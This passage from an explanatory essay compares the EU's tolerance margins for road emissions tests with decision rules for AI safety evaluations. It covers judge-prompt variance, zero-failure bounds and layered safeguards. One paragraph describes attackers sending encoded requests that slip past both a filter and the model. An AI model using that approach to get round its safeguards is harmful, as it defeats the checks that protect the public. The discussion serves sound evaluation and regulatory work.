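Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018) explain in *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* how the Commission, where they worked, arrived at the margin. The Commission's research centre first estimated that a road test could be up to 30 per cent more uncertain than a laboratory test. Ten points came from the permitted inaccuracy of the instruments and 20 from drift, because a gas analyser's zero reading can slowly shift during a long drive. This estimate did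 not cover the largest engines or the worst pattern of drift, so the Commission cautiously set the margin at 50 per cent. A 2017 review put the proportional errors at about 10 milligrams at the limit and drift at 10 to 25 milligrams, for a combined margin of 24 to 43 per cent.

These calculations favoured the manufacturer throughout. They included only drift that would raise the reading, and added some uncertainties in full so that instrument error alone would not make a car fail. Yet in 384 checks the drift averaged less than 0.5 parts per million, while the rules allowed 5. A car that truly emitted 110 milligrams would therefore usually have passed at a road limit of 120, and its maker could have known this from its own tests.

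The factor of 2.1 was openly a weaker limit, since it allowed 88 milligrams above the Euro 6 value and even the cautious estimate attributed only 40 of these to measurement. The factor of 1.5 began as an allowance for error, but it also worked as a weaker limit for any manufacturer that could predict its results. Guarded rejection in general likewise protects honest producers from unlucky measurements, but also lets producers that can predict their results aim for the far edge of the margin.

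Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors, and in December 2018 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, agreed with them. It ruled that the Commission had no power to amend the limit of 80, which was an essential element of the law (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a difference this large made it "impossible to know" whether a car met Euro 6 on the road. It left the factors in force for a time so that the EU could change the law.

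After the Commission proposed an amendment in 2019, the legislators disagreed about the decision rule. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), Parliament wanted to judge cars on the road result alone from September 2022, which would have been simple acceptance. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep a margin until the instruments improved. Parliament's rule could have worked with imperfect instruments, because manufacturers would have had to build cars clean enough to stay under the limit despite measurement error.

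In January 2022 the EU's highest court reversed the judgment, although its advocate general had sided with the cities, according to Courthouse News. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the cities lacked standing to sue because the regulation did not directly concern them. EU law bars member states from restricting approved cars, but the court read this ban as protecting access to the market, not as preventing cities from regulating local traffic. The court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to set the factors.

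The margin shrank anyway, because the instruments improved. It had already fallen to 43 per cent when the Commission's research centre reviewed more than 550 tests and found that 23 per cent would be enough, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) reports that the next cut, which took the conformity factor from 1.43 to 1.10, lowered the road limit from about 114 to 88 milligrams. DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* reports that the new rules also replaced the term "conformity factor" with "error margin".

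A legislature that leaves an AI test to an agency should expect the same dispute. If the legal limit is 5 per cent and the agency fails only models above 7, critics will say the agency has changed the law. The legislature can prevent this dispute by choosing the decision rule itself. If it wants to give developers time to adapt, it should state that allowance separately and not present it as measurement error.

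### Dividing the variance among its sources

The Commission could list the errors of a portable instrument and quantify each one. Generalizability theory does something similar for test scores. Psychologists developed it for cases such as examinations, where a mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the student. Researchers vary each of these factors, estimate how much of the variance comes from each one and from their combinations, and then predict how precise a different test design would be.

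Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to AI tests. In the safety experiment, four models each answered 36 requests from the AILuminate benchmark, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. Three judge models then labelled every answer eight times under each combination of five judge prompt wordings and three randomness settings, producing 50,760 verdicts for about $12 in total.

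The largest share of the variance, 43.9 per cent, came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. They largely agreed on the overall safety rate but not on which answers were unsafe. Judge wording and randomness each accounted for less than 5 per cent. One of the three judges was a smaller model, but this does not seem to explain the disagreement, which accounted for 60.6 per cent of the variance in a separate analysis with three frontier judges. The ranking of the sources is more reliable than the exact shares, since a different statistical model, better suited to rare outcomes, put the share from disagreement at 87 per cent.

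The small share for wording seems to conflict with the swings of 13 points on average that Zhang found. Part of the explanation may be that a language model wrote most of Messing's wordings as close rephrasings of one instruction, and Messing treats the estimate as a lower bound. More importantly, the variance of a single label is not the same thing as the uncertainty of the final score. Leaving out the smaller terms, the variance of the score is about

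σ²(request)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(request × judge)/(NM) + σ²(repeat)/(NVMR),

where N is the number of requests, V the number of wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of repeats. Disagreements about particular answers cancel out as the tester adds requests, because N divides that term. A wording that pushes the whole score up or down does not cancel out in this way, since only V divides its term. A tester who uses one wording keeps that error in full, even with a million requests.

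Ordinary confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the test procedure. In the safety data, the usual calculation understated the standard error by 43 per cent, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 80 per cent of the time. Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges would nearly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of using one of each. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and would reduce the standard error by only another 3 per cent.

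On the part of the problem that concerns the questions, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed list of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included.

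Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to 12 of 400 requests and never to the other 388. Its harmful rate on that list is exactly 3 per cent, and repeating the test will not change it. But 3 per cent is an uncertain estimate of the rate for the wider population of requests, because a different 400 might have included 8 or 18 that produce harmful answers. A law that limits the rate on an annexed list therefore needs a smaller margin than one that limits the rate on "requests for help with fraud", though it covers fewer requests.

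Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. As expected, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for accuracy on the fixed list of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed list but not on the wider population of questions. The researchers also used a generalized linear mixed model, a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question. It often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions.

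The same statistical model separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of AI models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning tasks. On the set about reading small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question, but their scores differed widely between questions. On the set about spotting logical fallacies, scores differed less between questions, but answers to the same question varied more. A tester should add more questions in the first case and repeat each question more times in the second. These benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so the analysis does not cover the effect of a judge prompt's wording.

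### A 5 per cent limit and 12 harmful answers

The effect on a legal verdict is easiest to see in an example. A judge finds 12 harmful answers in 400, or 3.0 per cent, and the law uses guarded acceptance. The model passes only if the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is below 5 per cent. If chance in the choice of requests is the only source of error, the standard error is

√(0.03 × 0.97/400) ≈ 0.85 points,

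and the upper bound is 3.0 + 1.645 × 0.85 ≈ 4.4 per cent. The model passes. The normal approximation is a little generous with so few harmful answers, and an exact calculation gives about 4.8 per cent, but the verdict is the same.

Now suppose that the tester picked the judge prompt from many reasonable wordings, and that the score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

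√(0.85² + 3²) ≈ 3.12 points.

The upper bound is then 8.1 per cent, and the model fails. It would still fail with unlimited requests if the test used only one wording, because the bound would be 3.0 + 1.645 × 3 ≈ 7.9 per cent.

More wordings do help. If the judge labels the same 400 answers under 16 wordings and the mean is again 3.0 per cent, the standard error is

√(0.85² + 3²/16) ≈ 1.14 points.

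The bound falls to 4.9 per cent and the model passes. Twelve wordings would be just enough.

| What the calculation includes | Standard error | Upper bound | Result at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the requests only | 0.85 points | 4.4% | pass |
| One wording out of many | 3.12 points | 8.1% | fail |
| Mean over 16 wordings | 1.14 points | 4.9% | pass |

At a harmful rate of 3 per cent, the assumed spread between wordings makes up only about 3 per cent of the variance of a single label, but more than 90 per cent of the variance of a score from one wording and 400 requests. A source of variance that looks negligible in Messing's kind of breakdown can therefore determine whether a system passes.

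A spread of 3 points may be too large for a model with such a low rate. The two safest models in Zhang's experiment had ranges of 2.0 and 4.2 points over twelve wordings, or standard deviations of roughly 0.6 and 1.3. In the example, the verdict with a single wording changes from pass to fail at a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the model would pass at 0.6 and fail at 1.3. A regulator cannot assume that the effect of wording is harmless just because the measured rate is low.

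If the law names one wording, 4.4 per cent is the correct bound for the quantity the law defines, even if other wordings give different rates. But a lenient wording makes the test easier for every model, so the public bears the error, whereas developers bear it if the wording is harsh. Before fixing the wording, a legislature should therefore check how much the measured rate varies between wordings. It may prefer to list 16 wordings in an annex and use the mean rate across them.

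The cost is hardly an obstacle, because the model under test doesn't have to answer again. Judging 400 answers with sixteen wordings takes 6,400 verdicts, which would have cost about $1.50 at the average price in Messing's experiment. Even a better judge at a hundred times the price would be cheap for a company about to release a frontier model. This weakens the main complaint against guarded acceptance, that it punishes developers for uncertainty they did not cause, because they can pay to remove most of this kind of uncertainty.

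### Errors that all the wordings share

Averaging works only on errors that differ from one wording to the next. Suppose the judge model does not recognise a working phishing page when the text is in Zulu. All 16 versions of the prompt go to the same judge, so all 16 miss it, and so does their mean. If b is the error they share and s the standard deviation of the rest, the typical size of the total error is

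√(b² + s²/V).

As V grows, this approaches b, not zero, so the tester ends up with a narrow interval around the wrong number. Messing makes the same point about averaging over judges, since they may have learned the same blind spots. OIML's guide has no remedy for this because it assumes that the laboratory has corrected all recognised significant systematic errors before applying a decision rule.

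Checking against human labels can reveal the shared error. Suppose people read all 400 answers and find 17 harmful ones, several of which the judge had marked harmless under every wording. The rate is then 4.25 per cent and the upper bound 5.9 per cent, so the model fails, even though it had passed on the mean over 16 wordings. People can read every answer in a test this small, but in a larger one they have to choose which to read.

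One of Messing's experiments offers some help with that choice. Nine people and three judge models labelled 50 answers about political institutions by which country they favoured. Single combinations of judge, wording and randomness setting agreed with the human majority on 66 to 84 per cent of the answers, with an average of 76.3 per cent. Averaging over judges and settings raised agreement only to 80 per cent. The combinations tended to match the human majority less often on the answers where they disagreed most with each other, with a correlation of −0.68 between variance and accuracy.

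People should therefore read the disputed answers first. The sample must also include randomly chosen answers that every wording labelled harmless, because all the wordings can produce the same wrong label without any dispute.

Human labels also contain errors. Messing's nine raters agreed only moderately, though their combined verdict was much more reliable than any single rater's. Several people should label each answer independently, at least in disputed cases. The law still has to define harm clearly enough for them to apply the same standard. Human labels tie the score to what people would count as harmful and not only to one judge model's verdicts, though some uncertainty remains.

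### What zero failures can prove

The normal approximation breaks down when a test finds no failures at all. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. The correct bound comes from asking how high the true rate p could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of no failures in n independent trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model produces no harmful answers in 3,000 trials, the result supports only the claim that its rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

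A harmful-answer rate of 0.1 per cent may be good enough for ordinary harms, but not for help with a biological weapon. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a nearly 10 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and 10,000 attempts by different people would produce about ten. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

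Even the bound of 0.1 per cent is often too optimistic. If the 3,000 trials consist of 300 requests sent ten times each, and the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, the tester has only about 300 independent trials and a bound of 1 per cent. If the judge catches just 60 per cent of harmful answers, the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 per cent. The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the tester tried.

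Requiring zero failures is also hard on developers. A model with a true failure rate of 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the 0.1 per cent bound that 3,000 trials without a failure can support, would fail such a test 45 per cent of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. With 10,000 trials, for example, the tester could allow up to four failures and still support a bound just under 0.1 per cent, and the same model would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

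Counting failures also treats them all alike. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that averages can hide how severe failures are, and that a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent, harmless ones. It recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. It cites aircraft systems, which must meet different reliability targets depending on the consequences of a failure. An AI rule could likewise set separate limits for insults, fraud and weapons, but this would make the statistical problem worse because the strictest limit would apply to the rarest event.

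At a limit of one in a million, the choice of decision rule almost determines the outcome before testing. Guarded acceptance would fail practically every model, because few testers can run three million realistic attacks and check the answers. Under simple acceptance or guarded rejection, a model with no observed failures would pass after any test, however small, and the public would bear nearly all the uncertainty.

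Combining safeguards lets developers avoid running millions of trials only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, if a model and a separate filter each fail in less than 0.1 per cent of cases, both fail less than once in a million. But an attacker looks for requests that defeat both. An encoded message that the filter can't read may also be one that the model has not learned to refuse, and then the two safeguards together may be little better than one. The tester therefore has to attack the whole system, which again requires millions of trials.

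For catastrophic harms, a rule needs evidence other than a failure rate, especially evidence of what the model can do without safeguards. A capability test doesn't depend on observing a rare event. If a version without safeguards can't give useful help with a weapon, the model's refusal rate hardly matters. If it can, or if the result is unclear, the regulator can require stronger protection without first proving that the safeguards fail. OpenAI did much the same when it treated GPT-6 Astra as having reached its "High" biological threshold as a precaution, which put the burden of the uncertainty on the developer and its users.
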